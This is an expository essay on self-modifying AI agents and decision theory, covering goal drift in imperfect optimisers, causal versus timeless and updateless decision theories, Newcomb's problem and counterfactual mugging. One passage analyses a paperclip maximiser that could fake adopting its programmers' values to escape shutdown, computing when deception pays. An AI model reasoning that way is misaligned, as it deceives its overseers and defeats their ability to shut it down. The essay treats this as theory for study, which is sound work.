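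### Agents that choose slightly badly

Theorem 16 applies to an agent that always finds the best action, which is unrealistic in any complicated environment. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) used the same model to examine whether an almost perfect agent would keep almost all of its performance. They considered four imperfections: a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, a discount factor that makes the agent too impatient, and choices that fall slightly short of the best. For each, they worked out how much value the agent could lose in the worst case, counting from a later step t onwards.

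With the first three imperfections the loss doesn't grow. If each step's utility is wrong by at most ε, the loss is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

and if the agent's probabilities for the next percept are wrong by at most ε, it is at most

2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

The step number t does not appear in either formula or in the one for impatience. These agents still perfectly optimise a slightly wrong objective. Judged by that objective, any change for the worse is a loss, so they pass the objective on unchanged.

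Imperfect choice is different. If the agent's policy at the outset falls short of the best by at most ε, then the expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

ε / γ^(t − 1)

until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), which is everything there is to lose. The limit grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step, and is therefore exponential. The reason is that the agent discounts. A loss that will be δ when it arrives at step t counts today as only γ^(t − 1) × δ. An agent that can overlook losses of up to ε today can therefore overlook enormous ones, provided that they are far enough away.

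With γ at 0.9 and errors of 0.01, the worst-case losses, out of a maximum of 10, are as follows.

| Imperfection | From step 1 | From step 23 | From step 45 | From step 67 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilities wrong by 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Beliefs wrong by 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Choices short by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 10 |

The agent with imperfect choices starts out as by far the best of the three but can end up with nothing. If it could install a successor that works perfectly until step 67 and is useless afterwards, the loss discounted to the present would be 0.9^66 × 10, or a little under 0.01, so it may well do so. A perfect optimiser would refuse even a loss this small. More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. With γ at 0.99, the limit takes about 230 steps to grow tenfold, compared with about 22 at 0.9.

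How worrying this is depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care that much less about the distant future, the loss is at most 0.01 by their standards too, and they have no reason to object. Tětek and colleagues think it more likely that designers would use a discount factor for practical reasons, such as keeping the computation manageable, while still caring about the long run. In that case, the agent could end up far from what they wanted.

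These are limits on the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that they don't expect every such agent to do so badly. They prove that some agent comes close to the limit, which is enough to rule out a guarantee. They leave for future work whether an agent whose errors were random and mostly tiny might do much better. They also wonder whether an agent that knew it could err would be warier of rewriting itself, but in their model its reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same error.

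An agent that only approximately maximises expected utility may lose its goals through a series of rewrites, none of which it would regard as a serious loss. An agent that also gave some weight to staying as it is might resist this gradual change, which is one practical reason for a designer to want goal stability as an aim in its own right. This might not work, however, because the agent would pursue that aim with the same imperfect choices.

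### When it pays to change one's goal

The argument so far relies on the assumption that a successor with different goals produces less of what the agent now wants, but Miller and colleagues collect cases in which it produces more.

In their opening story, the programmers of a paperclip maximiser begin to worry that it will one day turn them into paperclips. The maximiser considers promising to look after them, but it can see that it would later break the promise, once it no longer feared being turned off, and that the programmers can probably see this too. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

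Put this into the factory. Suppose the programmers can read the agent's code, and will shut it down after 20,000 paperclips unless they find that it cares about them. If it does, they let it run all year, and it spends half its capacity on paperclips:

EU(keep the goal) = 20,000

EU(adopt the shared goal) = ½ × 920,000 = 460,000

Both lines count nothing but paperclips, and the agent gives up counting nothing but paperclips.

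An obvious objection, which Miller and colleagues call a riddle, is that if the half-and-half agent's behaviour leads to more paperclips, the paperclip maximiser could simply behave that way and keep its utility function. This objection is decisive in the model of Everitt and colleagues, who prove that the realistic value of any self-modifying policy equals the value of performing the same actions in the world without self-modification. An agent in that model never gains anything by rewriting itself that it couldn't gain by acting differently. The answer to the riddle is that sometimes the rewrite itself has the effect. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who will shoot the agent, and then destroy everything it values, unless its utility function changes. Good behaviour with the old function won't satisfy him, because he checks the function itself.

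On the forum LessWrong, erratio asks whether anything could persuade Gandhi to take the pill, and imagines that he is the only person who can kill a researcher about to complete an unfriendly AI. If Gandhi cared only about minimising deaths, he could kill the researcher with his present values and wouldn't need the pill. The pill would be useful only if he couldn't otherwise bring himself to kill, but then he wouldn't be a pure maximiser of the kind the argument describes.

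Changing its goal is therefore likely to benefit an agent only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can at least partly see what its goal is. (Miller and colleagues make an exception for an agent that values the change for its own sake.) The theorems exclude this situation, because Hibbard assumed that the environment cannot read the agent's program, and Everitt and colleagues assumed that percepts do not depend on the agent's modifications. A programmer who reads the code and reaches for the switch violates both assumptions, so the story does not contradict the theorems.

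The reasoning about Gandhi and the pill is still sound. Miller and colleagues hold that a rational AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off by its *current* function. The agent in their story predicts the outcome of each option, scores the outcomes by its present values and takes the best option, as the stamp-refusing agent did. It reaches a different answer only because a fact about its world is different. So a maximiser will not necessarily keep its goals in every environment.

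If anything, this case strengthens the view that goal preservation is a side effect. An agent with a separate and sufficiently strong desire to keep its utility function would refuse the programmers' terms, make its 20,000 paperclips and be switched off, whereas a plain maximiser accepts the terms. In that situation, the maximiser doesn't approve of building another agent with its own goal, because a better design is available. Its reflective consistency therefore also depends on who is observing it.

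The agent would often do even better by pretending to change. In the factory, if it has a probability q of fooling the programmers for the whole year, deception is worth 20,000 + 900,000q paperclips, which exceeds 460,000 when q is above about 49%. In the story, the agent considers this and decides it would probably get caught. Other agents know about this temptation, so Miller and colleagues expect them to demand evidence that is hard to fake.

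An agent can benefit from changing its goals in other cases too. A negotiator that makes itself miserable with anything less than $80 out of $100 will probably get $80, unless the other side has done the same. A paperclip maximiser that expects enemies could visibly rewrite itself to hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then spend their time making green paperclips, which its original utility function counts like any others.

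Miller and colleagues offer scenarios from game theory but don't measure how common they are, so it is hard to say how often such cases would arise. They expect an AI far more powerful than anything around it to keep its goal, since it doesn't need anyone's goodwill. One that faces a few powerful rivals would probably make some changes to its goal. Under very fierce competition, where a slight disadvantage is fatal, agents might give up nearly everything they originally wanted in order to be good allies or unattractive targets. These cases challenge the "strong orthogonality thesis" of the paper's title, the claim that in any environment more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A more intelligent agent would spot more opportunities to gain by changing its goal, so its goal would depend on its intelligence.

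A series of such bargains can also leave an agent worse off by the standard of its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. Each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks, because it expects this to produce more of what it originally wanted. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By the shared function, the extra thumbtacks that peace would bring outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants paperclips gone, even though it accepted each change because doing so had higher expected utility under the function it held at the time.

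The agent could have protected itself at the first bargain by adding a clause to its new utility function to reject any later change that was a loss by the original one. But a utility function still tied to the old goal is a less convincing concession to an ally. A thumbtack maximiser, for example, would want to know how easily the agent's next rewrite could remove the value it had agreed to place on thumbtacks.

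## Why the same agent may replace its decision procedure

An agent that ranks its options by its current values has no inherent reason to keep its decision rule. The parcel program kept its rule because the cautious rule would have sent the parcel by the worse route. But an agent may get more of what it wants by switching rules, even if its current rule always picks the option with the highest expected utility. This is because other agents may respond to the rule itself, as the programmers responded to the paperclip maximiser's goal. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem.

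### A rewrite before the prediction

Suppose an agent that runs CDT gets access to its own code at 7 a.m. At 8 a.m., the Predictor, which is right 99% of the time, reads the code and puts $1,000,000 in box B if it expects the agent to take only B. Box A contains the usual $1,000. At 9 a.m., the agent, which may have modified itself, takes either B alone or both boxes.

If the agent leaves its code alone, it will take both boxes at nine, because by then nothing it does can change what is in B. It can work this out at seven. So it compares two successors:

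EU(successor that takes only B) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU(successor that takes both) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

The CDT agent accepts this calculation at seven because the Predictor will read the code it writes, which makes that code one of the causes of what goes into box B. At nine it would reject the same calculation, although an evidential decision theorist would still use it. At seven, CDT therefore recommends building a successor that doesn't follow CDT.

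The agent would pay up to $979,000 for the chance to edit its code. The edit would still be worthwhile if the Predictor were much less accurate, because taking only B is the better policy whenever the Predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The edit doesn't change the agent's goals, and the agent builds its successor because that successor will want money exactly as much as the agent does.

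A one-line exception would be enough for a single game, but an agent that doesn't know which games are coming needs something more general. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the LessWrong post that set out an early version of UDT, Dai pictures the ideal successor as a giant lookup table. Given unlimited time, its creator would enter the output it wants for every input the successor could receive. A real successor would approximate the table by working out what its creator would have entered. The creator uses its own decision theory to fill in the table, so some of a CDT creator's entries are strange.

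### When the Predictor has already looked

Now suppose the Predictor reads the agent's code and fills the boxes at six, an hour before the agent can edit that code. The Predictor knows the agent will get this access, and it predicts how the agent will use it and what the resulting successor will do at nine.

At seven, the agent considers the same two successors as before, but by then the Predictor has already either put the money in box B or left it empty. The dominance argument therefore applies to choosing a successor as well as to choosing boxes, so the agent makes sure that its successor will take both boxes in this game. In 99 cases out of 100, the Predictor has foreseen this and left box B empty.

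The agent may understand all of this. If it is sure that its successor will take both boxes, it gives box B a 1% chance of being full, so it values a successor that takes only B at $10,000 and one that takes both at $11,000. It expects to get very little, and it thinks a different rewrite would leave it with even less. To think otherwise, it would have to treat its choice at seven as determining what the Predictor concluded at six, and an agent that reasoned that way would not have needed to rewrite itself.

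Timeless decision theory (TDT) is an attempt to justify that kind of reasoning. According to Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it implements, wherever that computation runs. If the Predictor makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent, the agent should choose as though it controlled the forecast too. A TDT agent therefore takes only B, whether the Predictor read its code at six or at eight.

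A CDT agent free to choose any successor would not install TDT, even though TDT agents end up richer in Newcomb's problem. They end up richer because the Predictor expected them to take only box B. The CDT agent calculates that installing TDT at seven cannot change a forecast made at six, so a TDT successor would give up the $1,000 in box A for no gain.

The CDT agent therefore builds a successor known as Son of CDT, which Arbital's *Son of CDT* places between CDT and UDT. A UDT agent chooses as if it controlled everything logically correlated with its actions, whereas Son of CDT chooses as if it controlled only those correlated things that are also causally downstream of its own creation. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the example of a successor created at seven in the morning, which follows logical decision theory (the family that includes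 TDT and UDT) for correlations formed after that time and CDT for correlations formed before it.

The timing of the forecast is only a rough guide to whether Son of CDT takes one box or both. Suppose the Predictor copies the agent's code before the rewrite but doesn't open the file until afterwards. The rewrite has no influence on the forecast, even though the forecast comes later, so Son of CDT takes both boxes.

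CDT doesn't survive its first rewrite, but Arbital points out that the agents Son of CDT builds all keep the same special moment, seven o'clock, when that rewrite happened. Suppose Son of CDT builds a successor at noon, after a Predictor read its code at ten. A CDT agent at noon would regard the Predictor's forecast as beyond its control, but Son of CDT regards it as within its control, because the reading at ten was causally downstream of the rewrite at seven. It therefore builds a successor that takes only B. If the Predictor had read the code at six, it would build a successor that takes both.

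An agent that rewrites itself can lose money because its choice of successor depends on when others read its code. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at seven, and a blackmailer who can do $150 million of damage demands $100 million not to. He threatens only those he predicts will pay. If he is going to read the code after seven, the agent does best to build a successor that firmly refuses, and he leaves it alone. If he copied the code at six, the agent believes that nothing it writes can affect whether he makes the threat. Let q be the probability that he does. A successor that pays loses $100q million on average and one that refuses loses $150q million, so the agent builds one that pays. The blackmailer can predict this, so he makes the threat.

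Son of CDT can also fail to cooperate. Suppose two creators each write a program, and the programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without access to each other's code. Each program gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A CDT creator reasons that nothing it writes affects the other program, and that defecting earns more against either move, so it writes a program that defects. If both creators reason this way, each program gets 1, though each would get 3 if both cooperated.

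Dai conjectured that a CDT creator's ideal successor would take one box in Newcomb's problem, defect in this game, and be reflectively consistent. He thought that this successor could do no worse than a TDT agent in the same world, but that a world full of such successors would do worse than a world full of TDT agents. Another participant objected that the creators' decisions are not independent, because if both are trying to work out the smart thing to do, they will probably reach the same answer. That may well be a good reason to cooperate, but a CDT creator won't act on it because the connection between the decisions isn't causal.

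The same thread also describes Son of CDT differently, as an agent with the right decision theory but distorted preferences. On this view, it prefers the smaller sum in any version of Newcomb's problem set before a certain date. If that were correct, the agent would have changed its goals after all. The reply in the thread was that anyone who stretches the word "preference" this far could apply it to the ripples in a pond. This seems right, because Son of CDT takes the larger sum whenever it is simply offered a choice between the two, and a list of dated preferences can be made to fit any behaviour.

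### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent takes only B without having to rewrite itself. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, devised a game in which evidential agents get into difficulty as well. In counterfactual mugging, the Predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the Predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the Predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Assume that its predictions are reliable. Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

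EU(pay on heads) = ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950

EU(refuse on heads) = 0

The coin then lands heads. Paying now costs the agent $100 and gains it nothing, because the $10,000 was available only if the coin landed tails. An agent that updates on the result and then maximises expected utility refuses to pay.

This is true of evidential agents as well as causal ones. Taking only box B is good news about its contents, which the agent can't see, but paying the $100 isn't good news about the $10,000, because the agent can see that the coin came up heads. Before the toss, both kinds of agent would therefore rather build a successor that pays.

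An agent that runs UDT pays without rewriting itself. Dai wrote the game as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. On heads, the program runs the agent's decision algorithm. On tails, it runs the Predictor's forecast of what that algorithm would do on heads. The agent cares about how the whole program runs, so it doesn't discard the tails branch when it sees heads. If it pays, it ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends up with $100 either way. Paying has the higher average as long as it makes a favourable forecast more likely by more than one percentage point.

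The timing of the rewrite matters here too. Suppose the agent gets access to its code after the Predictor has made its forecast and tossed the coin, but before the agent sees the result. A comment under Dai's post explains how a CDT creator would reason in a similar position. If the coin landed tails, new code can't improve the forecast, which has already been made. If it landed heads, a successor that pays will lose $100. A successor that pays is therefore worth $50 less than one that refuses, whatever the forecast was, so the creator writes one that refuses.

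An evidential creator in the same position would write a successor that pays, because the code it chooses is good evidence of what a reliable Predictor forecast, and the creator doesn't yet know that the coin landed heads.

| When the agent can rewrite itself | CDT agent's successor | Evidential agent's successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the forecast and the toss | Pays | Pays |
| After both, but before it sees the coin | Refuses | Pays |
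| After it sees heads | Refuses | Refuses |

An evidential agent's successor therefore also depends on its parent's situation at the time of the rewrite, specifically on what the parent knew, whereas a CDT agent's successor depends on what its parent could still cause.

### The claim for timeless agents

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky claims that on a large class of problems, a causal or evidential agent that can modify itself will choose to imitate a timeless decision-maker rather than stay as it is. The claim only covers a choice between these two options.

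Suppose that at seven o'clock a CDT agent expects to play Newcomb's problem ten times. Nine of the Predictors will read its code later in the day, and one read it at six. Leave out whatever that early Predictor has put in box B, since the agent thinks it can't affect it. The agent then values its possible successors as follows:

| Successor | Nine later games | Box A in the early game | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
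| CDT | $99,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| TDT | $8,910,000 | $0 | $8,910,000 |
| Son of CDT | $8,910,000 | $1,000 | $8,911,000 |

If the agent can only stay as it is or install TDT, it prefers TDT by an enormous margin, as Yudkowsky claims. If it can also install Son of CDT, it prefers Son of CDT to TDT by $1,000.

The extra option makes the agent poorer. If the early Predictor knew that the only alternative to CDT was TDT, it would foresee a TDT successor and almost certainly fill box B, so the early game would be worth $990,000. If it knew that Son of CDT was also available, it would foresee a successor that takes both boxes, and the early game would be worth $11,000. The agent gives up an expected $979,000 to get the $1,000 in box A. It doesn't count this as a cost, because it doesn't think its choice at seven affects what the Predictor did at six.

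Nesov made a related point in a LessWrong discussion of how to summarise Yudkowsky's paper. Another contributor had described TDT as suiting the needs of a self-modifying AI. Nesov replied that causal and evidential agents might well become more like TDT agents, but that this was a somewhat different claim, because TDT is not a fixed point. A fixed point is a design that would choose itself as its successor. He doubted that any decision theory could meet those needs reasonably well, since it would have to consist of rules that the AI had little opportunity to rebuild. He suggested that the laws of physics or logic might qualify.

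Counterfactual mugging shows one way TDT can fail to be a fixed point. On the usual reading of the theory, a TDT agent still updates on what it observes. Once it has seen heads, it knows it will not get the $10,000, so it refuses to pay. Before the toss, however, it would prefer a successor that pays. It therefore also has a reason to rewrite itself, and the rewrite brings it closer to UDT.

### Where the rewriting stops

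An agent that can easily rewrite itself has a reason to keep doing so as long as it can find a design it prefers to its own. If it runs out of such designs, it has reached one that it has no reason to replace. In this sense, optimisation tends towards reflective consistency, even if the agent doesn't care about consistency.

Self-modification can stop at Son of CDT, or at UDT if everyone the agent meets responds only to what it does or would do. If somebody paid agents a fortune specifically for using the method of choosing in alphabetical order, a CDT agent that expected to meet this person might rewrite itself to choose that way. A UDT agent would have the same incentive. So an agent's final design also depends on whom it expects to meet.

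The new procedure may also depend on how much of the future the agent considers when it makes the change. A CDT agent that fills in the whole lookup table at seven gives every entry the same cutoff time. If it only adds an exception for Newcomb's problem at seven, it still uses CDT to respond to blackmail. If it first considers blackmail at noon, it will add a second exception that covers only blackmailers who read its code after noon.

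UDT avoids the arbitrary date, but which policy looks best before the evidence comes in still depends on the agent's initial probabilities and on how much it has calculated by then. Suppose the Predictor replaces the coin with the ten-thousandth digit of pi, and asks for $100 if the digit is even. An agent that chooses its policy before working out the digit can treat it as a fair coin and agrees to pay, while an agent that has already worked out that the digit is even refuses, because it knows it can only lose the $100. Choosing a policy early lets the agent accept more of these bets, but because it has calculated less, it may commit itself to a foolish policy. UDT doesn't specify how much an agent should calculate before it chooses.

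Suppose two CDT agents start with the same code, beliefs and values. One gets access to its code at seven and the other at noon, and a Predictor reads both agents' code at ten. The agent that rewrote itself at seven takes only box B and can expect $990,000. The other takes both boxes and can expect $11,000. Each successor approves of its own design and would not adopt the other's. By its own reckoning, the seven o'clock successor would lose $979,000 by switching, and the noon successor would lose $1,000. The designs differ only because one agent got access to its code five hours earlier. Whether or not this counts against CDT itself, it makes the time of the rewrite a reflectively consistent degree of freedom.

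## Whether a decision theory should be judged by its own approval

A CDT agent that expects to play Newcomb's problem will install a different decision procedure if it gets the chance early enough. One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on this, but many critics of CDT treat it as a refutation. Their argument, called the argument from self-abandonment, is that if following a theory leads an agent to abandon it, the theory was wrong about how to choose.

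### What the argument assumes

The agent that edited its code at seven, before the Predictor read it, built a successor that takes only box B. The argument concludes that taking only B is the rational choice at nine, even for an agent that never edited anything. Getting there from the agent's choice at seven requires two premises:

- *Same standard*: choosing a decision procedure and choosing an act answer to the same standard, so if a procedure is the right one to have, the acts it produces are the right acts.
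- *Binding*: the earlier self's verdict settles what the later self should do.

Without the binding premise, CDT is consistent at nine, because an agent that then compares procedures by what they will cause from that point on prefers one that takes both boxes, just as it prefers the act of taking both. Without the same-standard premise, the agent's verdict at seven is only about which procedure is most useful to install, not whether that procedure is correct. Similarly, a watch that runs five minutes fast may be the best watch for somebody who misses trains, even though it shows the wrong time.

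Philosophers have also debated these premises in connection with ordinary plans. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, sticking to a plan that goes against her present preferences. Some defend not reconsidering a plan. Others distinguish evaluating an act from evaluating a way of deliberating, and conclude that acting on a beneficial way of deliberating is rational even when the agent would prefer to do something else.

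### The same preferences, two verdicts

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms the idea that choosing how to make decisions is itself a decision problem. In one of its examples, an agent will play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent can edit its code at time 1. Somebody copies it at time 2, both copies can edit their code at time 3, and they play at time 4.

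At time 1, a CDT agent sees that any code it writes will end up in both players. If it leaves its code alone, both will defect and it will get 1, so it rewrites itself to make both cooperate and gets 2. If it misses this chance, it leaves its code alone at time 3 and defects, because it can no longer affect the other copy and defecting earns it 1 more whatever that copy does. The other copy does the same.

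Soares and Fallenstein conclude that maximising expected utility does not by itself determine the best action, because an agent also needs a method for working out what would happen if it acted differently. They call the agent's preferences and this method together its *optimisation target*. A CDT agent's target changes over time even though its preferences stay the same, because at each moment the agent treats as fixed whatever it can no longer causally affect.

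This is the kind of case in which the binding premise is easiest to accept. Someone who cancels a picnic because of rain has a reason that she lacked when she planned it. The agent at time 3 has only reached a point that it foresaw at time 1. (A defender of CDT will say that this is reason enough, since the agent could cause both players to cooperate at time 1 and can now affect only one of them.)

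Soares and Fallenstein want the premise to hold also when news arrives. They recommend that an agent choose a whole policy before it makes an observation, as under UDT, and then follow it. They argue that such an agent gives nothing up, because responding to each observation as an ordinary agent would is itself a policy, which it can choose whenever that is best. This is correct if "best" means best by the agent's expectations before the observation. Opponents of the binding premise deny that those expectations still count afterwards.

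Even a capable CDT agent repairs its reasoning only where the repair can still affect the outcome, so it still pays a blackmailer who copied its code before the agent could edit it. Soares and Fallenstein note that, on some ways of drawing the causal relations, the agent would give up $49 million to avoid an edit that made it refuse, because it expects refusing to cost $50 million more than paying.

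A successor that pays this blackmailer may approve of its own design. Soares and Fallenstein reject the design anyway, so they cannot think self-approval is enough to make a theory good. They use the argument from self-abandonment only to rule theories out, and they also judge a theory by how well its followers do.

### The extra clause

*Updateless Decision Theory* introduces UDT as a way to deal with dynamic inconsistency, which makes consistency sound like the aim. Yudkowsky described the relation differently when asked in an online discussion why it should worry anyone if a smart creature modifies itself for strategic advantage. He said, among other things, that he had got used to a theory in which dynamic inconsistencies don't arise, "not because there's an extra clause forbidding them", but because its simple foundations don't produce them. After that, a reversal of preference over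 time had started to look to him like any other reversal of preference.

It would be easy to add a clause to CDT telling the agent to carry out whatever plan it preferred at seven o'clock, and the agent would then stop reversing itself. The same clause would prevent any reversals by the alphabetiser without improving its choices. Consistency that comes from such a clause is therefore no evidence about the rest of the theory.

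An agent's plans and acts may agree even without a clause that makes them agree. Yudkowsky explains this by saying that a sound theory gives the same answer whenever the agent has the same information and values. He compared a theory that gives different answers in that situation to arithmetic in which two and two make four in Dallas and three in Minneapolis. On this view, a theory is consistent because it is sound, so a designer should look for a theory that chooses well and then check that it is consistent. If she aimed at consistency directly, she could get it just by adding the clause.

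His view of CDT agents that rewrite themselves follows from this. He worked out what such an agent would become if it started up on 11 July 2018. He complained that the rewrite would let the self of that date win without resolving the conflict between the agent's selves at different times.

But the comparison with arithmetic assumes part of what it should establish. Two plus two is the same in every city, but the best route to the coast depends on the city, and a defender of CDT can say that choices are like routes. The agent can affect the Predictor's forecast at seven but not at nine. Yudkowsky's comparison holds information and values fixed but leaves out what the agent can cause, which a causal decision theorist considers the most important thing about its situation.

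### The engineer's question and the agent's

Yudkowsky and Soares later proposed functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of TDT. An FDT agent considers what would happen if FDT recommended a given act, whereas a CDT agent considers what would happen if it performed the act. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects with a case of blackmail. A woman has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and she is certain that she will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT she should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the woman has already received the threat and nothing she does now can change that.

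This objection applies only if the blackmailer rarely makes mistakes, as a reader named James pointed out in the comments. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and that the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay. If he also threatens one in a thousand of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $100 on average and a policy of paying costs $1, so an FDT agent pays. Refusing is the better policy only if he threatens fewer than one in 100,000 of those who would refuse. Schwarz replied that in some cases the blackmailer is still reliable enough for an FDT agent to refuse. If he threatens one refuser in a million, refusing costs ten cents on average, so an FDT agent refuses, and one who is threatened anyway accepts ruin rather than pay $1.

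Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment about this case from neutral premises, but he separates two measures of success. A CDT agent does far better than an FDT agent if both face the threat, but the FDT agent may do better over a lifetime because blackmailers mostly leave it alone. An engineer can use the lifetime measure to decide what kind of agent to build. Schwarz doesn't think it settles what the agent should do, so he rejects the same-standard premise.

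An engineer wouldn't have to choose FDT either, because she could change the agent's values instead. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose each clone cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own, and so wants to minimise their total. If the other stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. A CDT agent with these values therefore never does worse by staying silent, and may do much better. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will likewise refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz would build an agent of this kind for a world like ours, where he thinks Newcomb's problem practically never arises. This approach is less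 helpful to an engineer who wants the agent to pursue a particular goal, since she would have to mix that goal with pride or sympathy.

James suggested treating thought experiments like the tests programmers run on small pieces of code. The decision theory would be a program that takes in a problem and returns a strategy, and the problem would be a program that takes in a strategy and returns a score. A theory passes if its strategy gets the highest score. This would usefully force people to specify what the blackmailer does when he errs. But the test scores strategies, so anyone who uses it accepts the engineer's measure from the start. Schwarz answered that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post.

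One of those tests concerns a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, but who would rather exist miserably than not at all. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. A CDT agent in his position has no children and is happier. A reader complained that this comparison is unfair because it gives the CDT agent better options. Defenders of CDT make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, where the Predictor offers the million only to people who will take one box. It seems hard to justify accepting the complaint in one case and dismissing it in the other.

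The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who thinks that CDT is wrong, has a more general worry about the same-standard premise. He points out that it can be rational to turn oneself into almost anything if somebody powerful enough rewards it. If a superintelligent being pays millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio, the belief may be worth acquiring even though it is false.

Carlsmith suggests that the argument might survive if it were limited to fair problems, or to rewrites with robust advantages. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in it. The reward for believing that Paris is in Ohio fails this test because it depends on a belief, not an act. Newcomb's problem seems to pass, because the Predictor fills box B for anyone it expects to take only B, whatever their reasons. But Schwarz notes that defenders of CDT will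 call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the winnings also depend on what is already in the box, which the player can't control. The restriction makes the argument more plausible, but it doesn't give defenders of CDT a premise they have to accept.

Carlsmith's own case against CDT doesn't depend on whether CDT approves of itself. Two identical programs, in identical rooms far apart, each choose between sending the other $1,000,000 and taking $1,000 for themselves. Neither can affect the other, but both must make the same choice. A CDT agent that thinks its twin has a 1% chance of sending the money values sending at $10,000 and taking at $11,000. Yet it knows that it will end up with $1,000,000 if it sends and $1,000 if it takes. Carlsmith observes that this objection applies equally well before and after the agent is copied. If he is right, a CDT agent's wish to rewrite itself is a symptom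 of an error that exists whether or not it can do so.

### What a later self owes to an earlier plan

Anthony DiGiovanni rejects the premise that an agent's earlier intentions bind its later choices. He uses a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, so the player can see whether the million is there. Before the game, she would like to be someone who will take only box B. Once she sees the million, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Following the philosopher Brian Hedden, DiGiovanni treats the earlier and later selves as two decision-makers who share values but have different evidence. In his view, the earlier self should bind the later one if it can. If it only forms an intention, the later self is no more obliged to carry it out than other people are to follow a social norm because somebody declared support for it.

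People carry out most of their intentions, but DiGiovanni thinks these cases are different. Usually either nothing relevant changes between the intention and the act, or the intention has already settled what the person will do. For example, someone who works up the willpower to go to the gym will find it easier to exercise than to turn back. But DiGiovanni struggles to imagine working himself up so much that he would feel worse taking both boxes than taking one when he can see the money.

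Carlsmith is more sympathetic to earlier selves. In the thought experiment Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a man from the desert only if he predicts that the man will pay him once they reach the city. Carlsmith says that in the desert he would willingly rig up a bomb to blow off his arm if he failed to pay, and asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies by imagining that the man's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, meets them in the city. The frail, harmless driver demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do so, and DiGiovanni thinks her son has no more reason to pay.

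The driver's decision depended on a prediction about the son, not his mother, and that difference matters to Carlsmith's side. DiGiovanni could answer that the son is now certain of his rescue, so the prediction no longer matters to him. A better reply to DiGiovanni is that he separates the selves because they have different evidence, but in the game between copies the agent learns nothing relevant between time 1 and time 3. His argument is therefore much stronger against paying in counterfactual mugging, or against leaving behind $1,000 that the agent can see, than as a defence of CDT in the original Newcomb's problem. An agent that can rewrite its code may also have little trouble turning an intention into a real commitment, and DiGiovanni agrees that it should do so when it can.

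The power to bind oneself can also backfire. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, describes a game in which box A is empty and box B holds $100 if an infallible predictor foresaw that the player would take only B. The player may also decide by tossing a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee. The player then bets on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

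A CDT player who decides one step at a time can take only B and then bet that the prediction was right, for a guaranteed $125. A CDT player who settles both steps at once can't stick to that plan, because once she is sure that B holds $100, she calculates that taking both boxes and betting against the prediction would earn $175. The only plan she can settle on is to toss the coin and bet against the prediction, which earns $75 on average. Schwarz advises her not to use the power to bind her later choices. But planning ahead harms her only because she assesses the plans causally. A player who took the prediction to vary with her plan would see that the supposed $175 is really a loss of $25, and would settle on the plan worth $125.

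The binding premise also leaves open which earlier self has authority. Carlsmith asks whether someone should follow the policy she would have chosen as a child, when she belonged to a religion she has since left. In counterfactual mugging, the agent may never have known about the game without also knowing how the coin landed. The verdict that supposedly binds it would then come from a point of view that nobody has ever held.

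### Commitments and present reasons

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* separates several reasons that could lead someone who doesn't already follow UDT to act as if she did and pay the $100 in counterfactual mugging.

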